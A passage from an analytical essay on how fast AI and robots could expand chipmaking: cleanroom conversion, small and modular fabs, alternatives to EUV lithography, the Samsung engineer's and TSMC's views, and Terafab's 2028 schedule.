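| Groundbreaking to finished cleanroom | 12–14 | 9–13 | 4–6.5 | 2–3.5 |
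| Order to delivery of an EUV machine | 12–18 | 9–13 | 7–10 | 3–5 |

Cognitive automation probably helps most with converting existing buildings, because people still have to do the construction and there aren't enough of them. The expert interviewed by Global Semi Research blames a shortage of workers for delaying three planned N3 phases until 2028. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, also said that permits, energy supply and a shortage of skilled workers limit new memory fabs. AI could help the available workers add more capacity by finding the buildings that need the fewest changes and planning conversions that interrupt production as little as possible.

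The benefit of conversion is larger outside Taiwan. Even with AI planning, an American cleanroom would take about 15 to 19 months to build. If tools take 9 to 13 months to arrive, using an existing cleanroom could save roughly half a year. Conversion would also avoid most of the time spent on permits, and existing staff could start ramping up production sooner than new workers could.

Under full automation, robots can finish a new cleanroom before its EUV machines arrive, so reusing an empty old building saves almost no time. A fab that already contains suitable tools is still valuable. Robots could also make conversions less disruptive by working in sealed areas at any hour, and could keep every existing tool running for longer.

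How easily existing buildings could be converted for a new chipmaking technology depends on the tools AI invents. Smaller tools that tolerate vibration could make it possible to convert thousands of ordinary factories into fabs. Larger tools, or ones that need a very different layout, would make even modern cleanrooms hard to reuse. During the year or so that AI needs to develop such tools, owners could still get more chips from the fabs they have.

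## Small, modular and differently designed fabs

Companies could also try to avoid large construction projects by building many small fabs. Each would need fewer workers and less equipment than a large fab, and a factory could make identical parts for many of them. Several organisations are working on such fabs, but today's small lines make prototypes, simple chips or research wafers.

### Why fabs became so large

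Around 1970, a fab cost about $4 million, or $31 million in 2024 dollars, according to an article reposted by SemiWiki. Samsung's fab in Texas should cost about $25 billion. Much of that money goes into tools, and owners want expensive tools to run all the time. Patel, Koch and colleagues (2025) estimate in *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool* that a $225 million EUV machine, working with many other tools, can produce more than $650 million worth of wafers a year. At that rate, each idle hour delays about $74,000 worth of wafers.

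Small fabs also waste tools because nobody can buy half a tool. Suppose a process needs 100 different kinds. On average, rounding up leaves half a tool of each kind unused, or 50 in total. A fab with 1,200 tools barely notices this, but the waste grows if several smaller fabs share the same work:

| Ways to make 20,000 wafers a month | Tools needed |
|---|---|
| One fab | 1,200 |
| Five fabs with 4,000 wafers each | 1,400 |
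| 24 fabs with about 830 wafers each | At least 2,400 |

Utilities are another reason to build large fabs. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* describes a typical fab with 1,200 tools and 1,500 pieces of utility equipment, where three of the four levels support the cleanroom. Chemical engineers often assume a plant's cost grows with its capacity to the power of 0.6. By that rule, 24 small water plants would cost about 3.6 times as much as one large plant with the same total capacity.

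Large fabs also make better use of scarce experts. Few people can repair an EUV machine or find the cause of a strange defect, and a small fab couldn't keep them busy. This advantage would mostly disappear under cognitive automation, since every small fab could run its own copy of the best AI engineer. Under full automation, robots could replace the specialist technicians too.

Cheap labour would shrink large fabs' advantage in utilities but not eliminate it, because a large tank needs less steel per litre than a small one. Nor would it be enough to remove the pressure to keep tools busy. As long as ASML can't meet demand, an idle EUV machine means fewer chips, and a rapid takeoff would make those chips more valuable. It would make sense to leave machines partly idle only once robots had made the machines plentiful.

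### Half-inch wafers without a cleanroom

The smallest design is Japan's Minimal Fab, which the national research institute AIST helped develop. It uses wafers 12.5 millimetres across and a set of small tools with a common design. The wafers travel one at a time in sealed carriers, so the fab doesn't need a cleanroom. AIST claims the design cuts the cost of manufacturing small volumes by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

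Yokogawa offers the minimal fab system for prototypes, small production runs and training, according to its *Semiconductor Tools for Prototyping and Small-Volume Production*. Shen reports in *Japan restarts minimal fabs to train semiconductor talent* that the Japanese government has revived the technology for teaching. Devices made with it typically have features of around a micrometre, whereas the finest wires on TSMC's newest nodes are 23 nanometres apart, centre to centre.

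A modern processor wouldn't fit on the wafer. The largest square chip that fits has sides of 8.8 millimetres and an area of about 0.8 square centimetres. The phone chip in the earlier yield example was 1 square centimetre, and the AI chip was 8.

The low price is also less of an advantage per unit of wafer area. SemiMedia's *Mini Fab brings new options to semiconductor production* (2020) gives a starting price of $5.8 million for the small line, compared with up to $10 billion for a TSMC fab that makes more than 100,000 wafers a month. The small line costs about 1/1,700 as much, but each of its wafers has only 1/576 of the area. To match the large fab's investment per square centimetre, it would have to finish a wafer about every 80 seconds. With a thousand steps per wafer and one minute per step, that would take about 770 tools, so each tool could cost at most about $7,500.

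Every modern fab uses sealed carriers, including the large ones. The carriers open only inside a small, very clean enclosure at the front of each tool, so the air in the hall can be dirtier than the air around the wafers. Using robots instead of people would reduce contamination further, because robots don't shed skin or clothing fibres. The owner could then install fewer fans and filters.

However, crews still have to open the tools for maintenance, and the pipes, power and cooling take just as much work. A less clean hall would probably save at most a few weeks of the two to three months estimated earlier for the cleanroom and utilities under full automation.

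### Fabs that come out of a factory

The American company Nanotronics has renamed itself CubeFabs after its main product, a fab that arrives as prefabricated parts. Architizer's *Nanotronics Cubefabs* describes a central "Cube" of 8,500 square feet for offices and services, surrounded by one to four wings of 19,000 square feet each. Each wing holds up to two cleanrooms. An owner can begin with one wing and add others later. The largest version covers less than 100,000 square feet (9,300 square metres).

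Nanotronics claims that prefabrication will make its CubeFabs much quicker to build, and that AI will monitor and correct production. But its first product is gallium oxide, a material for power electronics, and 3DTested's *Nanotronics promises modular, shippable chip fab facilities* describes the CubeFab's wings as factories for power switches. Power switches have far fewer layers and much coarser patterns than processors, so even a successful CubeFab would be weak evidence that the approach could work for leading-edge chips.

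The chip designer Jim Keller and Sam Zeloof founded Fab2, formerly Atomic Semi, in 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs* reports that the company designs everything from valves to lithography machines, and plans a "fab fab" to mass-produce complete small fabs. It aims to make prototype chips within hours. The best-known demonstration so far is Zeloof's work in a garage as a teenager, which produced features of about 300 nanometres.

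Fab2 claims to have a 120,000-square-foot headquarters in Austin and a 30,000-square-foot factory in nearby Lockhart, but local records don't support this, according to an *Austin American-Statesman* report that Yam News (2026) summarizes. State filings show a $3.9 million conversion of a much smaller warehouse, with about 6,000 square feet due in September 2026 and another 7,555 in February 2027. The head of Lockhart's economic development agency said Fab2 had not set up a factory there.

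A company that makes all its own tools could avoid the long chain of suppliers that limits ASML, but it would have to master the work of dozens of specialised firms. Few things would help more with that than an AI with expert knowledge of every tool, so Fab2's plan is more plausible with superhuman AI than it is today with about 84 employees.

### How many small lines match one large fab

NY CREATES's *Infrastructure and Capabilities* describes a research line in Albany, New York, with EUV lithography, tools for developing 7- to 5-nanometre processes, and 100,000 square feet of cleanroom. The line can start more than 10,000 full wafers a year. Matching a fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month, or 240,000 a year, would take up to 24 such lines. Twenty-four lines would need 2.4 million square feet (220,000 square metres) of cleanroom, more than five times as much as the large fab in the earlier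 construction example.

The small lines would also need at least 24 EUV machines, while five are enough for the large fab, assuming 20 exposures per wafer and the earlier average of 115 exposures an hour. The machine in each small line would work at only a fifth of that rate. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because several organisations share the Albany line for research and it wasn't designed for maximum output.

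For the smaller designs, the number of wafers has to be corrected for their area:

| Wafer diameter | Area compared with a 300 mm wafer | Wafers a month to match 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 mm | 1 | 20,000 |
| 200 mm | 1/2.25 | 45,000 |
| 12.5 mm | 1/576 | 11.5 million |

If a Minimal Fab could somehow run a leading-edge process with a thousand one-minute steps, each line would need 1,000 small tools to finish one wafer a minute. Matching the large fab would take 267 lines, or about 267,000 tools. Robots might eventually build that many, but they could build 1,200 large tools with much less material and floor space.

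### Printing chips without EUV

Since EUV machines are large, expensive and scarce, small leading-edge fabs would be much more practical with a different kind of lithography. An electron beam can draw a pattern directly in the resist without a mask. The basic limit on its speed is

writing time = charge per cm² × area to expose ÷ beam current

Raising the beam current makes writing faster, but the electrons then repel each other more and blur the pattern. Even the newest mask writers, which divide the current among many beams, take about 10 hours per mask. A 300 mm wafer has about five times the area of a mask's pattern, so one layer would take about 50 hours at that speed. Replacing one EUV machine would take roughly 6,000 mask writers.

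Masks need an unusually careful exposure, so a machine designed for wafers could be faster. Even if it were 100 times faster, though, a fab would still need about 60 of them for every EUV machine. According to heise online's *Chip lithography with X-rays aims to challenge ASML and TSMC*, engineers have worked on the method for more than 20 years and still consider it too slow for mass production. The method suits Fab2's prototypes well, since they need no mask and cover a small area.

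The American start-up Substrate wants to use X-rays from a particle accelerator. It claims that its machine can print features of 12 nanometres and match the resolution of High-NA EUV. Patel and colleagues checked the published images and found them promising but incomplete:

- **Spacing:** The lines are 12 nanometres wide with gaps of 24, so they repeat every 36 nanometres. The most advanced nodes need about 20 to 22. The small contact holes looked better, with a spacing of 30 nanometres.
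- **Alignment:** Substrate claims to align one layer with the next to within 1.6 nanometres. Patel and colleagues think 1.0 to 1.2 would be better for such small features, and ASML's newest machines achieve about 0.9 even between different machines.
- **Cost:** Substrate promises to halve the cost of a wafer. With favourable assumptions, Patel and colleagues calculated a saving of 25%.

(Their firm, SemiAnalysis, has worked with Substrate since 2022, though they say the analysts who checked the claims had no access to its confidential data.)

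Shorter wavelengths also make random errors worse. A photon at 6.5 nanometres carries about twice as much energy as an EUV photon, so the same dose contains about half as many photons. Random variation between features then grows by about 44%, and more contacts fail to print. Substrate hasn't disclosed its wavelength. It also hasn't disclosed how many wafers an hour its machine can expose, so nobody outside the company can tell how many machines a fab would need.

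If Substrate's machine costs around $40 million, as Patel and colleagues suggest, a small fab could better afford to leave it idle than an EUV machine. It is unclear whether the whole system is small. IO+'s *Substrate emerges from stealth to take on ASML and TSMC* describes a tool the size of a car, and heise online places the accelerator inside it, but Patel and colleagues describe a light source on the scale of an entire fab.

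Substrate plans to run the machines in its own fabs. In October 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that even in the best case it would need two years to develop the process, one for customers to design chips and one to ramp up, with volume production in late 2029. According to Google DeepMind (2026), its AI system AlphaEvolve has made Substrate's lithography calculations several times faster. That should speed up the design of experiments, but not work on the accelerator or tests on wafers.

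Other alternatives are further from the leading edge, or don't lead to smaller fabs:

- **Laser-driven X-rays:** Inversion Semiconductor in San Francisco hopes to make chips 15 times faster, but admits that a test machine is still years away. Its laser is about 30 metres long, according to 快科技's *造芯片快15倍！美国初创公司要用X射线挑战ASML* (2026).
- **A shared light source:** Dina (2026), in *xLight EUV bet*, reports that the American company xLight is raising $350 million for a new EUV source. One source could serve up to 20 EUV machines, which is enough for about 80,000 wafers a month, so it would favour even larger fabs.
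- **Stamping:** The Chinese company Prinano presses patterns into the resist. It claims to cut costs by 90%, but for chips that carry light, according to Uko (2026), in *Chinese startup claims photonic chip production without DUV lithography*.
- **New transistor materials:** Another Chinese start-up has opened a pilot line for chips made from extremely thin materials, on 200 mm wafers. It aims to match 5-nanometre chips without EUV by 2029, according to Jiang (2026), in *Chinese chip start-up launches 8-inch production line pilot for 2D chips*.

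### Would small leading-edge fabs open sooner?

With today's lithography, the smallest sensible leading-edge fab is one that keeps a single EUV machine busy. It would process about 4,000 wafers a month, a fifth as many as the large fab. Such a fab could not arrive as a few finished modules, because the EUV machine is too heavy and too sensitive to vibration. The fab's roughly 280 tools would fill a substantial building.

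Robots could probably put up that building a month or two faster than a full-size fab, since it needs fewer deliveries and its foundations take less time. This would bring forward the start of production mainly if the tools were already available. If the owner orders the EUV machine at groundbreaking, full automation would have even a large fab's cleanroom ready before the machine arrived.

Small fabs don't inherently have shorter queues either. In the earlier example, lots wait about 1.7 times their processing time for a single tool that is busy 85% of the time. With ten identical, equally busy tools sharing one queue, the usual approximation gives a wait of only about 0.1 times the processing time, because a lot can go to whichever tool is free first. A small fab has fewer tools of each kind, so it has to leave them idle more often to get the same short waits, and would therefore learn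 faster only by giving up output.

Processing wafers one at a time could speed up learning without making the fab smaller. Rapidus does this at every step, while other fabs still process wafers in batches in some tools. According to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*, the company hopes for fewer defects and more precise adjustments, but the equipment is more expensive and some tools have lower output.

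Rapidus still faces the usual difficulties of a new process. In November 2026, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the company had working transistors but was struggling to combine them into SRAM, the fast memory inside processors. This puts its 2027 target for mass production at risk. The problem may be unrelated to single-wafer processing, but it shows that an unusual fab design can't make up for an immature process.

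A better argument for small fabs is that builders would get more practice by building more of them. In many industries, the work per unit falls by about 15% each time the total built doubles. If that held for fabs, the hundredth large fab would take about a third as much work as the first. If builders split those hundred fabs into 500 identical small ones, the last would take less than a quarter as much work as the first small one. That further saving of about 30% could outweigh the 17% more tools in the earlier example once tools were plentiful.

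Builders could save much of the same time with one large fab divided into five identical halls, each with its own EUV machine and all connected to the same water and gas plants. The first hall could start running test wafers while robots were still equipping the fifth.

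## What chipmakers and takeoff modelers say about each other's claims

Many people who work in chipmaking expect even very capable AI to speed up the growth of chip output only slightly, while some AI takeoff forecasters expect it to transform physical industry within a few years. For example, Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra as saying that superhuman AIs would probably develop molecular nanotechnology a year or two after they began to invent much faster than humans. The two groups seldom respond to each other in detail, and their numbers often measure different things.

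### The Samsung engineer's case

The fullest argument from inside the industry is the Samsung engineer's essay discussed earlier. The engineer has built AI systems for chip fabs for more than three years. They posted the essay on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, because they thought its users overlooked manufacturing.

Over the next two to three years, the engineer expects AI office workers at ten times human speed to raise annual growth in advanced chip capacity from 14% to 17 or 18%, and in capacity for all chips from 7% to between 8.4 and 9.1%. Humanoid robots would hardly change these estimates. The engineer is 70 to 80% confident about the bottlenecks, but much less sure what such an AI could do.

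The argument has four main premises, and each has a good reply:

| The engineer's premise | Best reply |
|---|---|
| **Tools:** ASML makes about 65 EUV machines a year, and its specialised suppliers need time to expand. | ASML is already looking into 110 machines for 2028, without superhuman AI. |
| **Yield:** Engineers have to run real wafers. Steps interact in ways nobody can model, some faults appear only at volume, and sensors miss some problems. | This sets a minimum time for each fab, but many fabs can learn at once, and a copied process starts with most faults already fixed. |
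| **Waiting times:** Concrete has to harden, and new equipment has to run for weeks or months before some faults appear. | Much of this waiting overlaps with other work. |
| **Construction:** AI planning would save only three to six months. | This is about right for AI without robots. Robots could save much more. |

The engineer gives three reasons why humanoid robots wouldn't help much. A robot that confused two similar seals could cause enormous losses, so owners would test robots for months before trusting them. Fabs already use special-purpose machines for almost everything except maintenance and repair, and those machines do the job better than a humanoid could. A shortage of technicians wouldn't last, because people can train for entry-level jobs in 8 to 10 weeks.

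These are good reasons to expect little from robots inside a finished fab, but they apply much less to robots that build fabs, or that polish mirrors and assemble lithography machines for ASML and its suppliers. Others in the industry, including Wei and Micron's chief executive, also worry more about a shortage of skilled workers.

### What would change the engineer's mind

The engineer lists five kinds of evidence that would make them reconsider:

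- simulations that predict yield without real wafers
- growth in ASML's output to more than 200 EUV machines a year within two years
- concrete that reaches full strength in hours
- a new way to print chips without EUV that factories could scale up quickly
- past cases in which automation removed the need for repeated physical tests in a complex industry

Faster concrete shouldn't change anyone's mind, since concrete probably adds only weeks to a well-planned project. The other four would matter a lot.

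Aircraft development is a partial example of the last kind. Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for its 767, which entered service in 1982, but only 11 for the 787, largely because computer simulation had improved. Yet the 787 took more than seven years from launch to service, compared with about four for the 767. New materials and trouble with suppliers caused much of the delay. This supports the engineer's doubts about overall speed more than their doubts about simulation, because simulation replaced most of the wing tests but other parts of the project then determined how long it took.

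The engineer considers inventions such as better simulation and a new way to print chips implausible, and bases the estimate on today's technology. But if AI did all the design work ten times as fast as people, it would do 20 years of work in two years. ASML took 12 years to get EUV from research machines to high-volume production. Much of that time went into physical work that AI alone couldn't speed up, but it seems wrong to assume that the extra design work would produce no better tools.

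### Do long delays mean slow growth?

The engineer multiplies the current growth rates by 1.2 to 1.3. They call this multiplier "ultimately a guess" based on their experience and on published construction times, and don't calculate it from the delays.

A rough calculation gives a slightly higher figure than the engineer's guess. If every new fab opened three to six months earlier, capacity at any given time would be 3 to 7% larger. An earlier section estimated that AI could also get 10 to 20% more output from installed tools. Together, these gains would make output 14 to 28% larger after three years, equivalent to growth of 19 to 24% a year instead of 14%. The engineer's figures imply a gain of 8 to 11%, which looks somewhat low but reasonable for AI without robots over such a short period.

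The 14% baseline is a weaker point. If ASML reaches the output it has discussed for 2026 to 2028 and fabs retire no EUV machines, the number in use will grow by 22 to 24% a year. TSMC's wafer shipments in the first quarter of 2026 were 28.1% higher than a year earlier, according to Culpium's *TSMC to Musk* (2026). Neither figure measures leading-edge capacity directly, because newer chips need more EUV exposures per wafer and TSMC's shipments include older nodes. Still, strong demand already seems able to produce growth at least as fast as the engineer expects with superhuman office workers.

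The biggest problem with the engineer's estimate is that it covers only two to three years, although the engineer asks what would happen over the next decade. A fab that takes four years to build and ramp up can't add any capacity in that time, so the estimate leaves out every new fab that AI might lead companies to start.

Suppose a fab always takes four years, however good AI becomes. For the first four years, capacity grows at the usual 14% a year. But companies respond to AI by starting far more fabs, enough to double capacity every year once those fabs begin to open:

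| Years after AI arrives | Capacity with many more fabs | Capacity at 14% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 13.5 | 2.5 |

Growth averages 14% a year over the first three years and 45% a year over the first seven, even though no fab opens any sooner. The first three years alone would show no effect.

The example assumes that toolmakers can equip all those fabs, and the engineer's best reply is to dispute that assumption. If ASML's output could grow by only 20% a year, starting more fabs would just lengthen the queue for tools. The engineer's conclusion therefore depends much more on the premise about tools than on concrete, construction or yield, because a limit on tool supply can restrain growth for as long as it lasts.

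The engineer also suggests that we might safely rule out chip production contributing even 1% to the growth of AI capabilities. An estimate for two to three years can't support that claim. The engineer accepts, however, that better software could cause a takeoff in under a year without any new fabs.

### Wei's "no shortcuts"

The best-known statement of the industry's view comes from TSMC's C.C. Wei. On an April 2026 earnings call, a JPMorgan analyst asked him about Terafab, Elon Musk's plan to make chips for his own companies. Wei gave his usual figure of three to five years to build and ramp up a fab, and said "no shortcuts" or "no shortcut" three times (TSMC transcript, 2026).

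Wei knows as much about this as anyone, since TSMC is expanding in several countries at once. But he also called Intel and Tesla both customers and competitors of TSMC, and said that success depends on leading technology, excellent manufacturing, customers' trust and service. So part of his answer was about how hard it is to compete with TSMC, rather than how long it takes to pour concrete, install tools and process wafers.

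TSMC also has a commercial reason to discourage new fabs. Culpium points out that extra capacity would give customers more bargaining power when demand falls, and suggests that Wei may have wanted to give Musk doubts. Wei's numbers still fit the record of recent fabs fairly well. Nenni (2026), who has more than 40 years in the industry, endorses them in *TSMC to Elon Musk* but adds no engineering evidence.

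Wei probably meant that no company can skip a stage, and that even a very good one needs about three to five years with today's technology. He can't have meant that nothing could make a fab open sooner, because he said on the same call that TSMC was working with builders and toolmakers to bring its own schedules forward. He wasn't talking about superhuman AI or robots, so his answer doesn't contradict forecasts that assume them.

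### What Musk wants to build

Terafab, a joint venture between Tesla and SpaceX, is meant to secure computing power for both companies and for Musk's AI company, xAI, according to Yu (2026), in *Inside Terafab*. Musk wants to make, package and test logic and memory chips in one complex in Texas. Cherney (2026) reports in *SpaceX and Tesla’s Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says* that the eventual aim is one terawatt of computing power a year.

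Terafab's first stage should produce 100,000 wafers a month, and the eventual goal is a million, according to Culpium. Terafab has told equipment suppliers that it wants to reach the million in 2032, with 700,000 for memory and 300,000 for logic, according to a Nikkei report relayed on 鉅亨網's *#Terafab 新聞*. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* gives a slightly later date. TSMC took 37 years to reach a million, but it was expanding to meet demand, so its history is a poor guide to how fast anyone could do it.

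Terafab's aims of 300,000 wafers a month and one terawatt of chips a year don't fit together well. If each logic wafer yields 60 large AI chips that all work and use a kilowatt each, 300,000 wafers a month come to about 0.2 terawatts of chips a year. Terafab would need roughly five times as many logic wafers to reach one terawatt, or chips that use far more power.

The announced money doesn't cover the full plan either. The first investment is $16.8 billion, for a complex with 100 million square feet of manufacturing space, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*. The total may reach $119 billion, as Jin (2026) reports in *Началось строительство гигантского Terafab*. If a leading-edge fab for 25,000 wafers a month costs $20 billion, $119 billion buys capacity for about 150,000 wafers a month. Memory fabs may cost less per wafer,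 but capacity for a million wafers a month would still cost several times the announced total.

EUV machines might be less of an obstacle than money. If a logic wafer needs 20 EUV exposures and a memory wafer needs five, Terafab's full plan needs about 115 machines. That is more than ASML could make in 2028, but Terafab could spread the purchases over several years.

### Borrowed recipes and custom tools

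Intel joined Terafab in April 2026, but by October the companies still hadn't explained how they would work together, according to Cherney. Shilov (2026), in *Tesla hires 17-year Intel veteran responsible for billion-dollar fab startups*, reports that Terafab will license 14A, the node that follows Intel's current 18A. Tesla has also hired Gary Jiang, who started up new fabs for Intel. With a licence, Terafab wouldn't have to develop its own process, but it would depend on Intel finishing 14A on time.

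Musk also wants to change the chipmaking tools. In October 2026 he told a gathering of Tesla fans that he had visited fabs at TSMC, Samsung and other companies, and that they didn't use custom equipment. Terafab would start with existing tools, modify them to process wafers faster, and build its own where there were bottlenecks, according to *TSMC 회장 "테라팹 운영은 우리가"…머스크에 선긋기* (박, 2026).

Modifying the tools could work over several years, but in the short term it conflicts with the schedule, because engineers have to requalify every modified tool and a licensed process works best on the same tools that Intel uses. The gains from fixing one bottleneck are also limited. If the etching tools can handle 100 wafers an hour and the next-slowest group can handle 110, making etching 50% faster raises the fab's output by only 10%.

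Park reports that people in the industry think Musk's interest in chipmaking tools and processes could make close cooperation with him harder. Chipmakers worry that a customer who learned their methods would later compete with them.

### Can Terafab make chips in volume by 2028?

Crews had started building Terafab by mid-August 2026, and photographs in Jin's *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab* (2026) show that they had poured some of the foundations by late September. The main site is at Gibbons Creek, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*, and Terafab also has a research facility in Austin.

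On 20 October, Musk said the target for volume production at Terafab was the third or fourth quarter of 2028. He called the dates "very aggressive" and put "big error bars" on them. He also expected a first working SRAM test chip from the Austin facility in May or June 2027.

Rapidus is the closest comparison, because it is also new to leading-edge chips:

| | Terafab | Rapidus |
|---|---|---|
| Start of construction | About August 2026 | September 2023 |
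| SRAM | Test chip planned for May or June 2027 | Still struggling in November 2026 |
| Planned volume production | Second half of 2028 | 2027 |
| Time from start of construction to volume production | 23–28 months | 40–51 months |
| Customers | Musk's own companies | No committed volume customer in July 2026 |

Tom's Hardware reported that Rapidus lacked committed customers. Terafab has an advantage there, since Musk's companies can decide to buy its chips before anyone has proved the process works.

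To meet Musk's date, Terafab would have to move in its tools between July and December 2027, assuming it matches TSMC's one year from tool move-in to production. That would give builders 11 to 16 months to finish the cleanroom. Builders in Taiwan take about that long, but TSMC expects to need at least 21 months to reach the same point at its third Arizona fab.

Rapidus will need 25 to 36 months from the arrival of its first EUV machine to mass production, even if it meets its target. For Terafab to take that long and still meet Musk's date, its tools would have had to arrive by November 2026, about two months after the foundation photographs. Terafab therefore has to learn much faster than Rapidus, probably by copying a process that Intel or another company already has working.

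Terafab also needs tools quickly, and ASML's 2027 EUV machines are nearly sold out. When an analyst asked whether SpaceX had ordered any, Musk didn't answer directly, but thanked ASML and other suppliers for speeding up deliveries. Terafab may already be ordering simpler equipment. Hanmi, a South Korean company, has reportedly won an order for packaging equipment (Li, 2026, *Hanmi Semiconductor reportedly lands first back-end foothold at Terafab*). Terafab is reportedly also courting other Korean and Japanese suppliers, some of which doubt the schedule and the demand (Hsiao, 2026, *Musk's Terafab reportedly targets memory output on par with Samsung's DRAM capacity*).

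A veteran analyst expects Terafab to take five to ten years to materialize, according to Focus Taiwan's *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (2026). The analyst was talking about the whole complex, so the estimate doesn't flatly contradict Musk's date. Five to ten years from October 2026 is late 2031 to late 2036, and Terafab's own schedule doesn't reach a million wafers a month before 2032.

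### TSMC's offer to run a fab in Texas

In October 2026, Wei confirmed that TSMC was in talks with Terafab and had sent teams to Texas to evaluate sites. He was open to various forms of ownership and cooperation but insisted that TSMC would have to run the fab (黃, 2026, *台積電法說》合作Terafab有譜？*). Earlier that month, Musk had written that "we will build and run the fab" and that TSMC could at most sublease part of it (Chan, 2026, *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US*).

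Wei's interest is compatible with his earlier view of shortcuts. If TSMC leased part of a building put up by Musk's companies, it could use its own staff and a proven process there, much as it does in Tainan. This might well be the quickest way to make leading-edge chips at the site, but success would mainly show what TSMC can do with a building it didn't have to construct, and would reveal little about whether a newcomer can skip years of learning.

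### What success or failure would tell us

If Terafab built and ran the fab itself and reached good yields at high volume by the end of 2028, Wei's estimate of three to five years would look too cautious. That result would be strong evidence that money, urgency and a licensed process can make up for a lack of experience. But the fab would still have taken more than two years from groundbreaking, so it wouldn't show that anyone could build one in months.

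A few thousand wafers with poor yield would be much weaker evidence, even if Musk called that volume production, because Wei's three to five years include the full ramp. If Terafab got its EUV machines by moving ahead of other customers, the world would have about as many leading-edge chips as it would have otherwise.

Missing the date would be weaker evidence than meeting it, because Musk often misses dates and another miss wouldn't be surprising on either view. Suppose Terafab has a 30% chance of meeting the date if newcomers can build fabs that fast, and a 5% chance if Wei is right. The 5% allows for luck or a generous definition of volume production. Someone who began with even odds between the two views should then give the faster one a probability of 86% after a success, or 42% after a failure.

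Politics might also cause delays. In November 2026, Democrats won the governorship of Texas, and officials in Cameron County turned down a property tax break for SpaceX. Musk's companies may now face closer scrutiny there, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 鉅亨網. Terafab's main site is in a different county, but its permits could also face closer scrutiny.

If Terafab is delayed, the reason would be more informative than the date. If a finished cleanroom stood empty while Terafab waited for EUV machines, that would support the Samsung engineer's premise about tools. If the tools arrived on time but the yield stayed low for a year, that would support the premise about physical tests. Either outcome would provide little evidence about full automation, because people will do most of the physical work.

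### Where the two sides really disagree

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once we compare what each person assumes and estimates:

| Who | AI and robots assumed | What they estimate | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung engineer | AI does all office work; robots mainly replace technicians | Growth in the world's chip capacity | 2–3 years |
| Wei | Today's | Time to build and ramp one fab | 3–5 years |
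| Musk | Today's | Date of one fab's first volume output | Until late 2028 |
| Binder | AI and robots do all work with present technology | Growth of a whole economy | First few doublings |
| Forethought | AI and robots do all work; new technology later | Doubling time of robots | First doublings and beyond |
| Cotra | Superhuman AI invents new technology | Date of new inventions | 1–2 years |

So the engineer's and Binder's figures could both be correct, and Wei's answer conflicts with neither.

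Some disagreements about facts remain:

- **How fast the suppliers of EUV machines can expand with help from AI and robots.** The engineer expects little change, and Binder's model has no separate industry for lithography machines.
- **How many rounds of physical tests a new process needs.** The engineer thinks AI can't remove the need for them. Optimists think superhuman AI could get by with very few.
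- **How soon robots will be reliable enough for precision work.** Through normal research, the engineer thinks capable humanoid robots are extremely unlikely within ten years. Binder assumes they already exist and asks what follows.
- **Whether AI will find a practical way to make leading-edge chips without EUV.** The engineer sees no plausible route, while forecasts like Cotra's imply that AI would find one quickly.

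The supply of EUV machines seems the most important of these for the first few years. If production of these machines can grow tenfold in three or four years, as estimated earlier for full automation, the engineer's conclusion will soon be out of date. If ASML's suppliers can't expand much faster than they do today, chip production will lag far behind the growth rates in the models until another technology replaces EUV.

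### How an engineering study could settle more of this

Epoch AI thinks debates about the future of AI have neglected this kind of question. Forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but rarely about how difficult it would be to build a particular technology. Growth in GDP is a poor substitute, because an economy could grow very quickly without producing the one thing that matters most. In July 2026, Epoch AI called for studies that follow three steps:

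1. Choose a specific technology and define it precisely.
2. State how many AIs there are, how fast and capable they are, and what physical equipment they control.
3. Estimate how long they would need, or what resources.

Epoch AI could think of only one public example, Binder's separate study of energy. He designed a simple solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could build, and found that it could double within weeks.

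One objection is that nobody can predict technology this way. Epoch AI answers with the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903, 41 years before a rocket first reached space, that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. It admits that it chose a successful prediction and that many similar attempts probably failed. Tsiolkovsky also showed only that such rockets were possible, not how long they would take to develop, which is the harder problem for fabs.

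Another objection is that we can't model an intelligence far above our own. Epoch AI replies that we can model AIs that match top human experts. If a billion of them could build something within a few years, smarter ones surely could too. If they couldn't, we would at least learn which steps a smarter AI would have to find a way around.

The Samsung engineer's essay comes close to this method. The engineer defines the AI clearly and lists the main obstacles, but then guesses a growth rate instead of working through the steps. A fuller study could estimate how quickly a billion expert-level AIs and a hundred thousand skilled robots could take a copy of an N2 fab, with a capacity of 25,000 wafers a month, from bare ground to full yield. It could then repeat the calculation for a hundred fabs, where the supply of tools matters far more.

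Fabs should be easier to study than nanotechnology, because people already build them and know how long each stage takes. But TSMC, ASML and Zeiss keep many of the most useful numbers secret, such as how many rounds of tests a production ramp needs and how long it takes to polish a mirror. A few engineers from these companies, working with people who model AI, could probably narrow the range of estimates more than another model of the whole economy would.

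## What the remaining delay means for takeoff and for regulating chips

A new fab can't contribute to AI progress until it opens. In the meantime, companies can write better software, design better chips for existing fabs, and use more of those fabs' output for AI. How much fab lead times matter for takeoff depends on how much progress these three methods can produce.

### Growth without new fabs

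The total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Leading-edge fab capacity normally grows about 14% a year. Over three years, those rates would increase computing power 36-fold and fab capacity by only about half. Nearly all of the growth in computing power must therefore have come from better chips and from using more of the wafers for AI.

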